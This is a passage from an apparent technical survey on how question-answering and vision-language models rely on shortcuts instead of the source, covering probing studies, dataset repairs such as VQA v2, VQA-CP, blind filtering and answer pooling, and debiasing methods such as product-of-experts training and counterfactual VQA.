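Besides attention, researchers have recently studied a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these activations whether a model had relied on an image.

They could not directly tell whether the model had used the image, so they compared its responses with and without it. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when not given the image, said it could not see one. To reduce differences in subject between the two groups, they also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed.

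The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on these matched cases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Text of the response only | Activations with the image | Difference between activations with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
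| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The highest scores, in the last column, are the least informative because those probes used activations from the run without the image, including activations for the response itself. If the model wrote that it could not see an image, the probe could detect that statement, which also determined the label.

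Probes that used only the run with the image did 1–13 points better than a classifier given only the response text. The activations therefore contain some information about the label, but the label is an imperfect measure of image use. A model that uses the image may still give the same answer without it by guessing correctly. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong and that their evidence is correlational.

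They also hypothesize, based mainly on differences between the benchmarks, that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist.

Kuleshova and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the activations and measured the effect. They studied what they call the "dark space", a part of the activations that has almost no direct influence on which word the model produces next. In four consecutive layers, they shuffled this part between all positions in the text except the first. As a control, they shuffled a different part, which did similar damage to the model's general language ability.

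Two datasets used passages that contradicted well-known facts and tested whether the model preferred the passage's answer. The other three had no passages and tested the model's recall of stored facts. The results for Qwen3-8B are below.

| Dataset | Tests | Unchanged | Dark space shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Passage | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| ConflictQA | Passage | 98% | 54% | 99% |
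| Cities | Stored facts | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Sports | Stored facts | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| Celebrity | Stored facts | 96% | 95% | 80% |

Shuffling the dark space greatly reduced use of the passage but hardly affected stored knowledge. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the NQ-Swap score fell from 83% to 65% and the ConflictQA score from 96% to 92%. Strengthening the dark space made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the benefit shrank when the change was too large.

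It is harder to tell from the dark space whether a particular answer relied on the passage. Kuleshova and colleagues combined the dark space's share of the activations with a measure of stored knowledge to detect claims that the source did not support. Their detector ranked an unsupported response above a supported one 58–77% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, where chance is 50%. The detector is too unreliable to settle individual cases, and it requires access to the model's activations. It also does not identify which question words the model used, so an auditor would still need to edit the question to find them.

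### Why a few words are often enough

A few question words can determine the type of answer needed and rule out most candidates. "When" calls for a time, "who" for a person and "how many" for a number. If the source contains only one candidate of the right type, the rest of the question is unnecessary. For example, the passage for the SQuAD question about the Sony Pictures hack had only one date.

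The information that a word like "when" gives about the answer can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a passage contains 100 equally likely possible answers, four of which are dates. Choosing from all 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but choosing from the four dates takes only 2. The word "when" therefore provides about 4.6 bits, or about 70% of the information needed.

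### Easy patterns come first

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether models learn this kind of shortcut before they learn to understand the rest of the question. They reworded SQuAD questions by machine-translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. For each question, they made a hard version, whose passage had several candidate answers of the right type, and an easy version, which left out the sentences containing the other candidates.

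BERT reached 90 F1 on the easy training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard ones. It also needed less capacity to learn the easy questions. When Lai and colleagues limited how many of the 768 numbers in its last layer it could use, it needed 96 to reach 91 F1 on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones.

They then mixed the two versions in different proportions. BiDAF, an older reading comprehension model, scored 69 F1 on hard test questions after training only on hard ones, but 55 when 90% of the training questions were easy. For example, it could no longer pick out the year Luther graduated when the passage also gave the year he entered university. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model can answer most of the training questions with a shortcut, the few remaining errors do little to make it learn anything else. However, the second training set also had only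 a tenth as many hard questions, which may explain part of the drop.

Models may learn to look for the answer in a passage's first sentence more easily than they learn to match the type of answer. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and a similar model on SQuAD and Natural Questions examples that three shortcuts could all solve: looking in the first sentence, choosing the sentence worded most like the question, and matching the type of answer. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve. The models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, a shortcut that does not require the question.

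On multiple-choice questions, the models at first tended to choose options that shared words with the passage and question. By the end of training, they relied more on individual option words that tended to indicate the right answer. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models could detect shared words from the start but needed hundreds of training steps to learn which option words were useful.

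### The cost of ignoring the source

The usual training method also does little to make a model use the source when the question almost determines the answer. For each example, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero.

Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the source. If p is the true probability in the data and m is the model's estimate, the average loss is:

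average loss = H(A|Q,V) + E[log₂ (p(A|Q,V) / m(A|Q,V))]

E is the average over the data. H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both the question and the source. The last term is never negative and is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right, so the lowest possible loss is H(A|Q,V).

A model that ignores the source can do no better than give the correct probabilities based on the question alone. By the same argument, its lowest possible loss is H(A|Q). The difference is:

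loss gap = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

The conditional mutual information I(A;V|Q) measures how much the source reveals about the answer once the question is known. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove this result for images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, but the same derivation applies to passages and tables.

For example, suppose the answer to a question is always "yes" or "no" and the image always determines which. The loss with the image can then fall to zero, so the gap equals the uncertainty about the answer without the image. If a share q of the answers are "yes", the gap is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

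| Share of "yes" answers | Lowest loss without the image | Lowest loss with it | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.00 bit |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 0 | 0.14 bits |

The last row covers the VQA questions that begin "Is there a clock", 98% of which have the answer "yes". A model that starts by giving each answer a 50% chance has an initial loss of 1 bit. Learning how common "yes" is removes 0.86 bits, and learning to use the image can remove at most the remaining 0.14.

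Even when the gap is small, a model must use the source to reach the lowest loss, as long as the gap is above zero. But the gap does not determine which solution a model will learn. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that vision-language models favour the text because their language component is already well trained when they start learning from images. The incentive to use images also varies by subject. In the ten subject areas the team tested, images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

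The derivation also shows why a model might ignore most of the question. If F is the first few words and R is the rest, ignoring R loses I(A;R|F,V) of information about A. In the easy version of the Luther question, the passage contains only the date 1506, so a model that uses "when" loses nothing by ignoring "graduate". If the passage also contains 1501 and the two dates are equally likely, ignoring the rest of the question loses 1 bit. If a model is trained mostly on passages with a single date, learning what "graduate" means therefore improves its predictions little.

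## Changing the dataset so that the source is needed

When the question almost determines the answer, learning to use the source barely improves a model's score, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model uses it. Dataset builders can change the questions, the sources or the answer options so that the source matters more. Each change blocks particular shortcuts, but most leave others open or create new ones.

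### Pairing each question with two images

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by giving most questions in the original VQA dataset a second image with a different answer. For each question, a worker looked at the 24 images most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became the reference. A question-only model gives the same answer for both images, so it can be right about at most one of them.

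The pairs vary the answer to each question. Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because even if half of all yes/no questions had the answer "no", a model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes".

The table shows accuracy on the original and balanced questions. The second-to-last column is for models trained on a balanced set about the size of the original dataset, and the last column is for models trained on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large.

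| Model | Original test | Balanced test | Balanced test, trained on balanced data | Balanced test, trained on all balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| Simple network with image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |

The models with images lost six to seven points on the balanced test, about as much as the question-only model. This suggests that most of the lost points had come from common answers, although the paired images are also hard to tell apart. Training on balanced data helped the models with images much more than the question-only model. The challenge winner's lead over the question-only model grew from 12.8 to 14.6 points with the same number of examples, and to 16.1 with the full set.

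The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. A question about the colour of a banana, for example, had none because nearly every banana in the collection was yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the second image had the same answer as the first. By a rough calculation, a fifth of the question-image combinations therefore have no counterpart with a different answer, and a question-only model could in principle still score about 60%.

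A much stricter test counts a question as correct only if the model is right about both images. A question-only model scores zero on every pair whose answers differ. One attention network trained on the original data scored 50.31% on the balanced test but got both images right for only 13.5% of the pairs. Training on balanced data raised the pair score to 17.7%. Dataset builders who collect pairs should report this score as well as ordinary accuracy.

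### Reversing the common answers

VQA-CP changes how the data is divided and needs no new images. Its builders grouped the VQA questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set (*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, 2017). They assigned the groups so that the training set covered as many of the test set's concepts as possible. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The second version has about 245,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions of 65 types, according to *MUTANT* (2020).

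Accuracy fell sharply for every existing model the builders tested. A stacked attention network, for example, scored about 52% on VQA v2 and 25% on the second version of VQA-CP. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" to questions about sports does badly when the right answer in the test set is usually "skiing".

VQA-CP exposes this shortcut better than it removes it. It keeps the original questions, so a question-only model trained on part of the test set would learn the new common answers just as easily. Since the reversal makes common training answers rare in the test set, a model can also gain accuracy by avoiding them, whether or not it uses the image.

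### Unanswerable questions, anonymous names and contrast sets

In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in its passage, so a model can pick the phrase that best fits the question without checking whether the passage supports it. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked workers to write questions that the passage does not answer, although it contains a plausible wrong answer. A strong model that scored 86 F1 on the original SQuAD scored only 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

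These unanswerable questions make it harder to answer by matching words, but many contain a negation that signals they are unanswerable. Changing the passage instead of the question would avoid this, because the same question would be answerable with one passage and unanswerable with another.

The arbitrary markers that replaced names in the CNN articles block a different shortcut, by keeping a model from using facts it has learned about the people involved. But they do not hide which name occurs most often, and a large current model may recognise a well-known event from the rest of the article.

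Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. Experts on a dataset make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model's score is the share of examples for which it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

The experts have to edit the source to test whether a model needs it. In the passage about the Super Bowl, they could swap the places where the two teams practised and keep the question about the Broncos. A question-only model would give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong. If they instead replaced "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question, a model might use the new word to guess the new answer.

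Contrast sets take a lot of expert time to write, so they are usually small and used only for testing. They also include only the changes the experts thought worth making, so a model may do well on them and still rely on a shortcut that nobody thought of.

### Filtering out what simple models can guess

In SWAG, a model reads a short description of a scene and picks which of four sentences is most likely to come next. Its builders generated many wrong endings with a language model and trained simple classifiers to tell them from the real ones. They kept replacing the wrong endings that the classifiers identified until the classifiers did little better than chance.

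When SWAG was released, the best model scored about 59%. About two months later, BERT scored 86%, roughly as well as a human expert. HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, then showed that BERT could score about 75% on SWAG from the endings alone. SWAG's filter had removed the differences that its simple classifiers could detect but left many that BERT could learn.

AFLite deletes whole examples instead of replacing options. It uses a pretrained model to convert each example into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. It removes the examples that the classifiers most often get right without having trained on them, then repeats the process. Filtering SNLI this way lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92% to 62%.

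That drop does not show how many of the deleted examples had artifacts, since an example can also be predictable because it is easy. The numbers given to the classifiers usually represent the whole example, including the source, so the classifiers may be using the source legitimately. Someone who wants questions that need the source should run AFLite on the question and options alone.

### Writing questions to fool a model

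Another approach is to reward people for writing questions that a model gets wrong. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, tested whether this makes questions depend more on the passage. They collected 4,340 four-option questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, law school exams and Wikipedia. For half of the questions, a model called UnifiedQA answered as soon as the worker submitted the question, and the worker received a bonus if the model was wrong.

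The researchers then withheld parts of the input from DeBERTa, a different model they had trained on RACE. The table covers the questions on which people agreed most on the answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Input | Ordinary questions | Written to fool a model |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Passage and options | 74.6% | 54.0% |
| Question and options | 45.0% | 41.9% |
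| Options only | 34.7% | 30.6% |

The adversarial questions were much harder than the ordinary ones with the full input. Without the passage, they were only slightly harder, and the 3.1-point difference could be sampling error. Retention was 0.30 for the ordinary questions and 0.33 for the adversarial ones, so by this measure adversarial writing did not make the passage more necessary.

It did make the question more necessary. Without the question, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 54.0%. Many of the ordinary questions evidently had one option that fitted the passage best, whatever the question was.

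The result makes sense given the workers' incentive. UnifiedQA always had the passage, so workers earned the bonus by making the passage hard to use and gained nothing by keeping clues out of the question. They wrote more questions about numbers and more generic ones, such as "which of the following is correct?". To get questions that require the passage, a better incentive would be to pay workers when a question-only model fails and a person with the passage succeeds.

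### Filtering by blind accuracy

The most direct fix is to run models without the source and remove the questions they answer correctly. MMMU-Pro and MMStar both did this for questions about images. Asadi and colleagues propose a version called B-Clean for comparing a given group of models. They run every model in the group without the images and remove each question that any of them answers correctly. They then compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

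They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Benchmark | Questions | Kept | Removed | Removed if blind successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 85.5% |

Lucky guesses account for many of the removals, so the result does not show that three quarters of these questions can be answered without their images. Suppose that every question needs its image and that three models guess independently among five options. All three would be wrong 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the time, so the filter would remove 48.8% of the questions, although all of them need their images. With four options, as Asadi and colleagues describe their copy of MMMU-Pro, it would remove 57.8%.

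The last column, calculated from the models' blind scores, shows the share of questions B-Clean would have removed if the models' successes had been independent of each other. If their successes had overlapped as much as possible, B-Clean would have removed only 45–50%. On MicroVQA, the actual share is close to the figure for independent successes, so many of the models' successes there were probably luck, although the models may also know different things about microscopy.

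### Why a filtered score can fall below chance

With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on all the MicroVQA questions but only 15.4% on the 240 that B-Clean kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.1% on those 240 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.2%. Random guessing would score 20–22%, so GPT-5.1 seems to do worse than chance on them.

The filter can produce such a score. It kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. If the wording leads the model to the same wrong option when it has the image, it will do worse than random guessing. If it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero. With 240 questions, the margin of error is about five points, so chance may also have lowered the score.

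GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly with the images and about 456 without them, a net improvement of about 185 questions. B-Clean kept only about 37 of the questions that the model answered correctly with the images. The remaining net improvement of about 148 was on questions that B-Clean removed, so the filter discarded about four fifths of the evidence that the model uses images.

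Asadi and colleagues advise against treating B-Clean scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering. Those models have an advantage because the filtering didn't remove the questions that they can answer without the images. On MMMU-Pro, for instance, newer models still scored well above chance when given no images.

### Choosing how strict the filter should be

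Other filters require more evidence before they remove a question. The table gives the share of flawless four-option questions that each filter would remove if the models guessed independently.

| Filter | Removes a question if | Flawless questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | Any of three models is right | 57.8% |
| QuALITY filter by Eltahir and colleagues | At least two of three models are right | 15.6% |
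| MMGist | Five models, with eight tries each, are right more than half the time | Under 0.1% to 10% |
| First stage of ASTERISM | Four models are all right for every order of the options | Under 0.4% for each image |

For the filter that Yuan and colleagues used to build MMGist, the upper figure assumes that a model makes the same guess all eight times, and the lower figure assumes that it guesses afresh each time. The blind filter removed 40.7% of the original 23,250 questions, far more than guessing could explain, which is good evidence that many of the questions were answerable from the text. But the filter would keep a question that the models answer blind 45% of the time, even though that is well above chance.

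A very strict filter misses much more. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that are supposed to require several images. Their first filter, which tested whether models could answer from one image, removed only 545 questions. Two more models then audited the rest, with a person settling disagreements, and the researchers ran a second filter. After these steps, they concluded that 24.2% of the questions could be answered from one image or from the question alone.

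Blind filters also tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question appears to need its source. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer blind and those that nearly every model got right with the image, then checked the rest for errors. Of the 8,831 remaining questions, they found that 1,569 (18%) were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer or had a scoring problem. A person should therefore check the questions that survive a filter.

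### An audit of MMStar

MMStar's builders used blind language models to select questions that need their images, so the benchmark is a practical test of filtering. In the October 2026 audit by Degtiarev and colleagues, the share of questions on which the image made no difference was only 3.2 points higher than expected by chance. They consider this compatible with a filter that removed most of the shortcuts, though stronger models might answer more of the questions from the text.

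The audit also found 134 questions (8.9%) on which every readable answer was the same option, but not the reference answer. Some of these references may be wrong, but agreement between models does not prove it. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with about 26% after the researchers shuffled the questions. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore offer the list only as a guide to which questions people should check first.

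The method works less well on yes/no questions. On HallusionBench, the size of the improvement from the image was no better than chance at identifying the questions designed to depend on the image.

### Rewriting questions instead of deleting them

Deleting questions makes a benchmark smaller and can remove whole subjects. Cho and colleagues rewrote some of the faulty questions and kept the images. A language model wrote new options that each combined evidence from different images, a second model checked that only one was correct, and people reviewed the result. The final set includes 1,406 rewritten questions. Before seeing the reference answers, reviewers answered 94% of these questions correctly and judged that 98% needed more than one image.

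Cho and colleagues tested the repaired benchmark by running 23 models with all the images greyed out, with one visible, and with all visible. A single image typically recovered 78% of the improvement that all the images gave on questions they had removed, and 18% on questions they had kept. They had chosen most of the removed questions by auditing what each image contained, so this result depends less on the failures of particular models than a B-Clean score does.

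Even so, the models often answered from a single image, which a better benchmark reveals but does not prevent. For the three models that Cho and colleagues examined most closely, 75–85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the model gave when shown only one of the images. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched about half the time.

### Rules for writing the options

Teachers have long followed rules that keep multiple-choice options from giving away the answer. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues used language models to check questions from twelve benchmarks against 19 of these rules. For example, every wrong option should be plausible, and all the options should fit the question grammatically. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or generated automatically. Every HellaSwag question they checked broke at least two rules.

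The percentages below are rough because the checks are imperfect. The best model matched human judgements about the rules 82% of the time, but a program that never reported a fault would have matched them 74% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues also found that attempts to fix a benchmark can introduce new faults. When a language model added options to MMLU to make MMLU-Pro, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Such errors lower models' scores, which can make the benchmark look harder than it is.

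In GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, the share of questions with several correct answers is 4%, down from 18%, but the share whose options do not fit the question grammatically is 79%, up from 68%. When three models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to repair them, the share that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

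### Pooling the options of several questions

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by rejecting three bad options. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues proposed answer pooling to make this harder without writing anything new. They take several questions about the same passage or image, combine their options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. The model may use each option only once.

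Pooling makes it much harder to guess a whole group correctly. For N questions and M options in the pool, a random assignment is entirely correct with probability:

(M − N)! / M!

Five questions with four options each give a pool of 20 options. If each option can be used only once, the probability of guessing all five answers from the pool is 1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million. Guessing the same five questions separately would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

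All the models scored lower with pooled options. These are some of the results for QuALITY:

| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |

Gemma 3 12B overtook gpt-oss-120b, which had apparently gained more from eliminating options. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the longer list with correct answers to questions about other articles, every model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. The models therefore lose accuracy because the wrong options are plausible, not because the list is longer.

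However, pooling does not make the source more necessary. The table shows how much of their accuracy the models lost on average when they answered without the source.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 56% | 49% |
| RACE | 43% | 37% |
| MMMU-Pro | 35% | 36% |
| Video-MME | 34% | 27% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the models lost a smaller share with pooled options. A model that can answer a question from general knowledge can still answer it when the list is longer. The true floor is also higher than the formula gives, because models can often tell which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, 82–97% of the models' choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random choices. A model that can do this is nearly as likely to guess correctly as it was before the options were pooled.

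Pooling also lets builders create unanswerable questions by deleting the correct answer from the pool and allowing the model to reply "none". The wording of the question stays the same, so it cannot reveal that the question is unanswerable, as it can in SQuAD 2.0. When Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five answers in each QuALITY group, Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 17% of the affected questions, and Qwen3-8B to almost all of them.

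The method needs several questions about the same source or topic, and an option written for one question may also correctly answer another. A check by three models flagged this problem in 7.5% of the QuALITY questions.

### Which repair suits which fault

The right repair depends on what the audit found. The last column of the table gives a way to check whether the repair worked.

| Fault | Repair | Check |
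|---|---|---|
| Most questions of one type have the same answer | Pair each question with two sources that give different answers | Count the pairs the model gets entirely right |
| The model knows the facts already | Change or invent the names and facts in the source | Run a newer model without the source |
| The model remembers the test | Write new questions | Compare blind accuracy on old and new questions |
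| The model picks whatever phrase matches the question | Add unanswerable questions by changing the passage | Train a question-only model to predict which are unanswerable |
| The options reveal the answer | Rewrite the options, or ask for an answer without them | Train a model on the options alone |
| The model eliminates weak options | Pool the options of related questions | Look for options that answer two questions |
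| One image or paragraph is enough | Rewrite the options so that each combines several pieces of evidence | Show the model one piece at a time |
| Some questions do not need the source | Remove those that several models repeatedly answer blind | Test a model that was not part of the filter |

Filtering suits a benchmark with a minority of faulty questions. If most questions share a fault, such as a lopsided distribution of answers, filtering leaves a small and unusual set, and effort is better spent collecting new sources or questions.

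After any repair, the builders should train a new question-only baseline on the repaired data. The old baseline learned the old artifacts, so it may score at chance even if the repair introduced new ones.

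## Changing the training so that the model uses the source

Collecting new data is expensive, and repaired datasets often keep some of their artifacts, so researchers have also looked for ways to train a model on flawed data without letting it rely on a known shortcut. They call this debiasing. They developed most of the early methods for visual question answering and usually tested them on VQA-CP, the version of VQA in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets.

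### Training alongside a question-only model

A question-only model can help to prevent a shortcut as well as reveal one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use such a model during training, a method called ensemble debiasing:

1. Train a simple model that can use only the shortcut. For VQA-CP, it sees only which of 65 types a question belongs to, such as "What color is".
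2. For each training example, multiply the simple model's probability for each answer by the main model's, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the loss from these combined probabilities, but update only the main model.
4. Drop the simple model and test the main model alone.

The second step is called a product of experts. If p is the main model's probability for an answer and b is the simple model's, then:

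combined probability of answer a = pₐbₐ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

Training on an example raises the main model's score for the correct answer in proportion to one minus that answer's combined probability, and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its combined probability. The main model therefore learns little from an example if the simple model assigns the correct answer a high probability.

Suppose 100 training questions ask what colour a banana is, and the answer is "yellow" for 80 of them. The simple model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8. The main model starts by giving "yellow", "green" and "white" a probability of one third each. The table shows how much these examples raise the main model's score for "yellow".

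| Examples | Ordinary training | With the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Each yellow banana | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Each other banana | −0.33 | −0.80 |
| All 100 bananas | +46.7 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the yellow bananas have more total effect than the others, so the main model learns to associate the question with "yellow". When the simple model is included, the updates from the two groups cancel out, and learning which colour is most common doesn't lower the main model's loss. The main model can still lower its loss by using the images to distinguish yellow bananas from green ones.

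*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains the question-only part at the same time as the main model instead of beforehand. The question-only part produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before calculating the loss. In the paper's example, this raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.80 to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 (using natural logarithms). For a green banana, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The model therefore learns less from the yellow banana and more from the green one.

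### When the shortcut is more reliable on some questions

The product of experts relies on the assumption that, among examples with the same correct answer, the shortcut is unrelated to everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They modified natural language inference examples by adding one token that usually indicated the correct label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. The simple model received only the first token, while the main model received both.

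When the first token was unreliable, the label it indicated was correct a third of the time, but the main model gave that label an average probability of only 22.5%. During training, the main model had learned to cancel out the simple model's expected mistakes, and it still did so when tested alone.

To avoid this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide how much to trust the simple one on each example x. They call this version the learned mixin:

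combined probability of answer a = pₐbₐ^g(x) / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ^g(x)

The weight g(x) is never negative, and when it is zero the simple model has no effect. In the test with two tokens, the weight was about 1.9 when the first token was reliable and almost exactly zero when it was not. The indicated label then got an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct value of one third.

The main model can also learn to set the weight near zero on every example, which removes the simple model's influence on training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the simple model's contribution to favour particular answers.

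On VQA-CP, the network scored 39.18% with ordinary training and 39.93% with the product of experts. The learned mixin raised this to 48.69%, and the penalty raised it to 52.05%. The last figure is probably too high, because the strength of the penalty was tuned on the test set.

### Shortcuts that use the passage

Ensemble debiasing also works for shortcuts that a question-only model cannot use. For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues built a simple model that favours sentences containing distinctive words from the question. They then tested the main model on Jia and Liang's passages, which contain an added sentence that resembles the question. In a second experiment, they removed all TriviaQA questions about places from the training data and tested the model on those questions.

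| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Learned mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a misleading sentence (F1) | 42.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.9 |
| TriviaQA questions about places | 41.2% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary TriviaQA | 59.3% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The best method gained about nine points on the misleading passages and lost about five on ordinary ones. Part of the gain depended on knowing how Jia and Liang had made the test. Their added sentences never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, so Clark and colleagues had designed the simple model to ignore numbers and pronouns. Without this adjustment, the gain fell to about six points and the loss rose to more than six.

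The model will probably do somewhat worse on ordinary data, because the shortcut helps there. Clark and colleagues also point out that the main model learns little from examples the simple model can answer, so it effectively has less training data.

### Removing what the question reveals

Another approach is to remove the clues from the network's internal representation of the question. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, add a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the answer from this representation alone. They train the part of the main model that reads the question to help answer correctly and to make the adversary fail:

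loss = main model's loss − λ × adversary's loss

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too large, the representation may lose even the information that the answer to a "What colour" question should be a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore also reward the model for being more certain with the image than the adversary is without it.

This raised the accuracy of a widely used network on VQA-CP only from 39.74% to 41.17%. On questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number, accuracy fell from 46.05% to 35.48%. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) describes failures such as a model answering "beach" to a question that called for an animal, which suggests that the model had become worse at using the question.

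### Subtracting the effect of the question

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, try to keep the useful part of what the question reveals. They want a model to know that the colour of a banana must be a colour, without assuming that it is yellow. They train a question-only part alongside the main model, keep it at test time, and choose the answer with the highest value of:

score from question and image − score from question alone

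For example, suppose "yellow" scores 3.0 with the image and 2.5 without it, while "green" scores 2.6 and 1.0. An ordinary model would answer "yellow", which scores higher with the image. Subtracting the scores without the image leaves 0.5 for "yellow" and 1.6 for "green", so the answer becomes "green", whose score the image raised more.

The method needs an estimate of what the model would answer without the image. Niu and colleagues assume that, in this case, the parts that use the image would not favour any answer. With this assumption, one network scored 55.05% on VQA-CP, compared with 38.46% after ordinary training. When they assumed instead that those parts would follow the distribution of the training answers, it scored 38.06%, so the benefit depends heavily on this assumption.

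### Training on counterfactual examples

Developers can also debias a model by adding training examples that contradict the shortcut. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and natural language inference examples just enough to change the correct label. When workers edited the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with different labels, much as VQA v2 pairs the same question with different images. Models trained on only the original or only the edited examples often failed on the other kind, while models trained on both did well on both.

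Editing by hand is slow, so several methods for visual question answering generate the examples automatically. They hide or change an important object or word, or pair the question with a different image. One of them, MUTANT, reached 61.72% accuracy on VQA-CP.

Niu and colleagues object that generated examples change how often each answer appears in training. VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model can overcome a lopsided training set, so they consider it unfair to compare methods that add such examples with methods that leave the training set unchanged. The objection matters when comparing methods, but much less when someone just wants a better model and can add whatever data helps.

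### Pointing the model to the right part of the image

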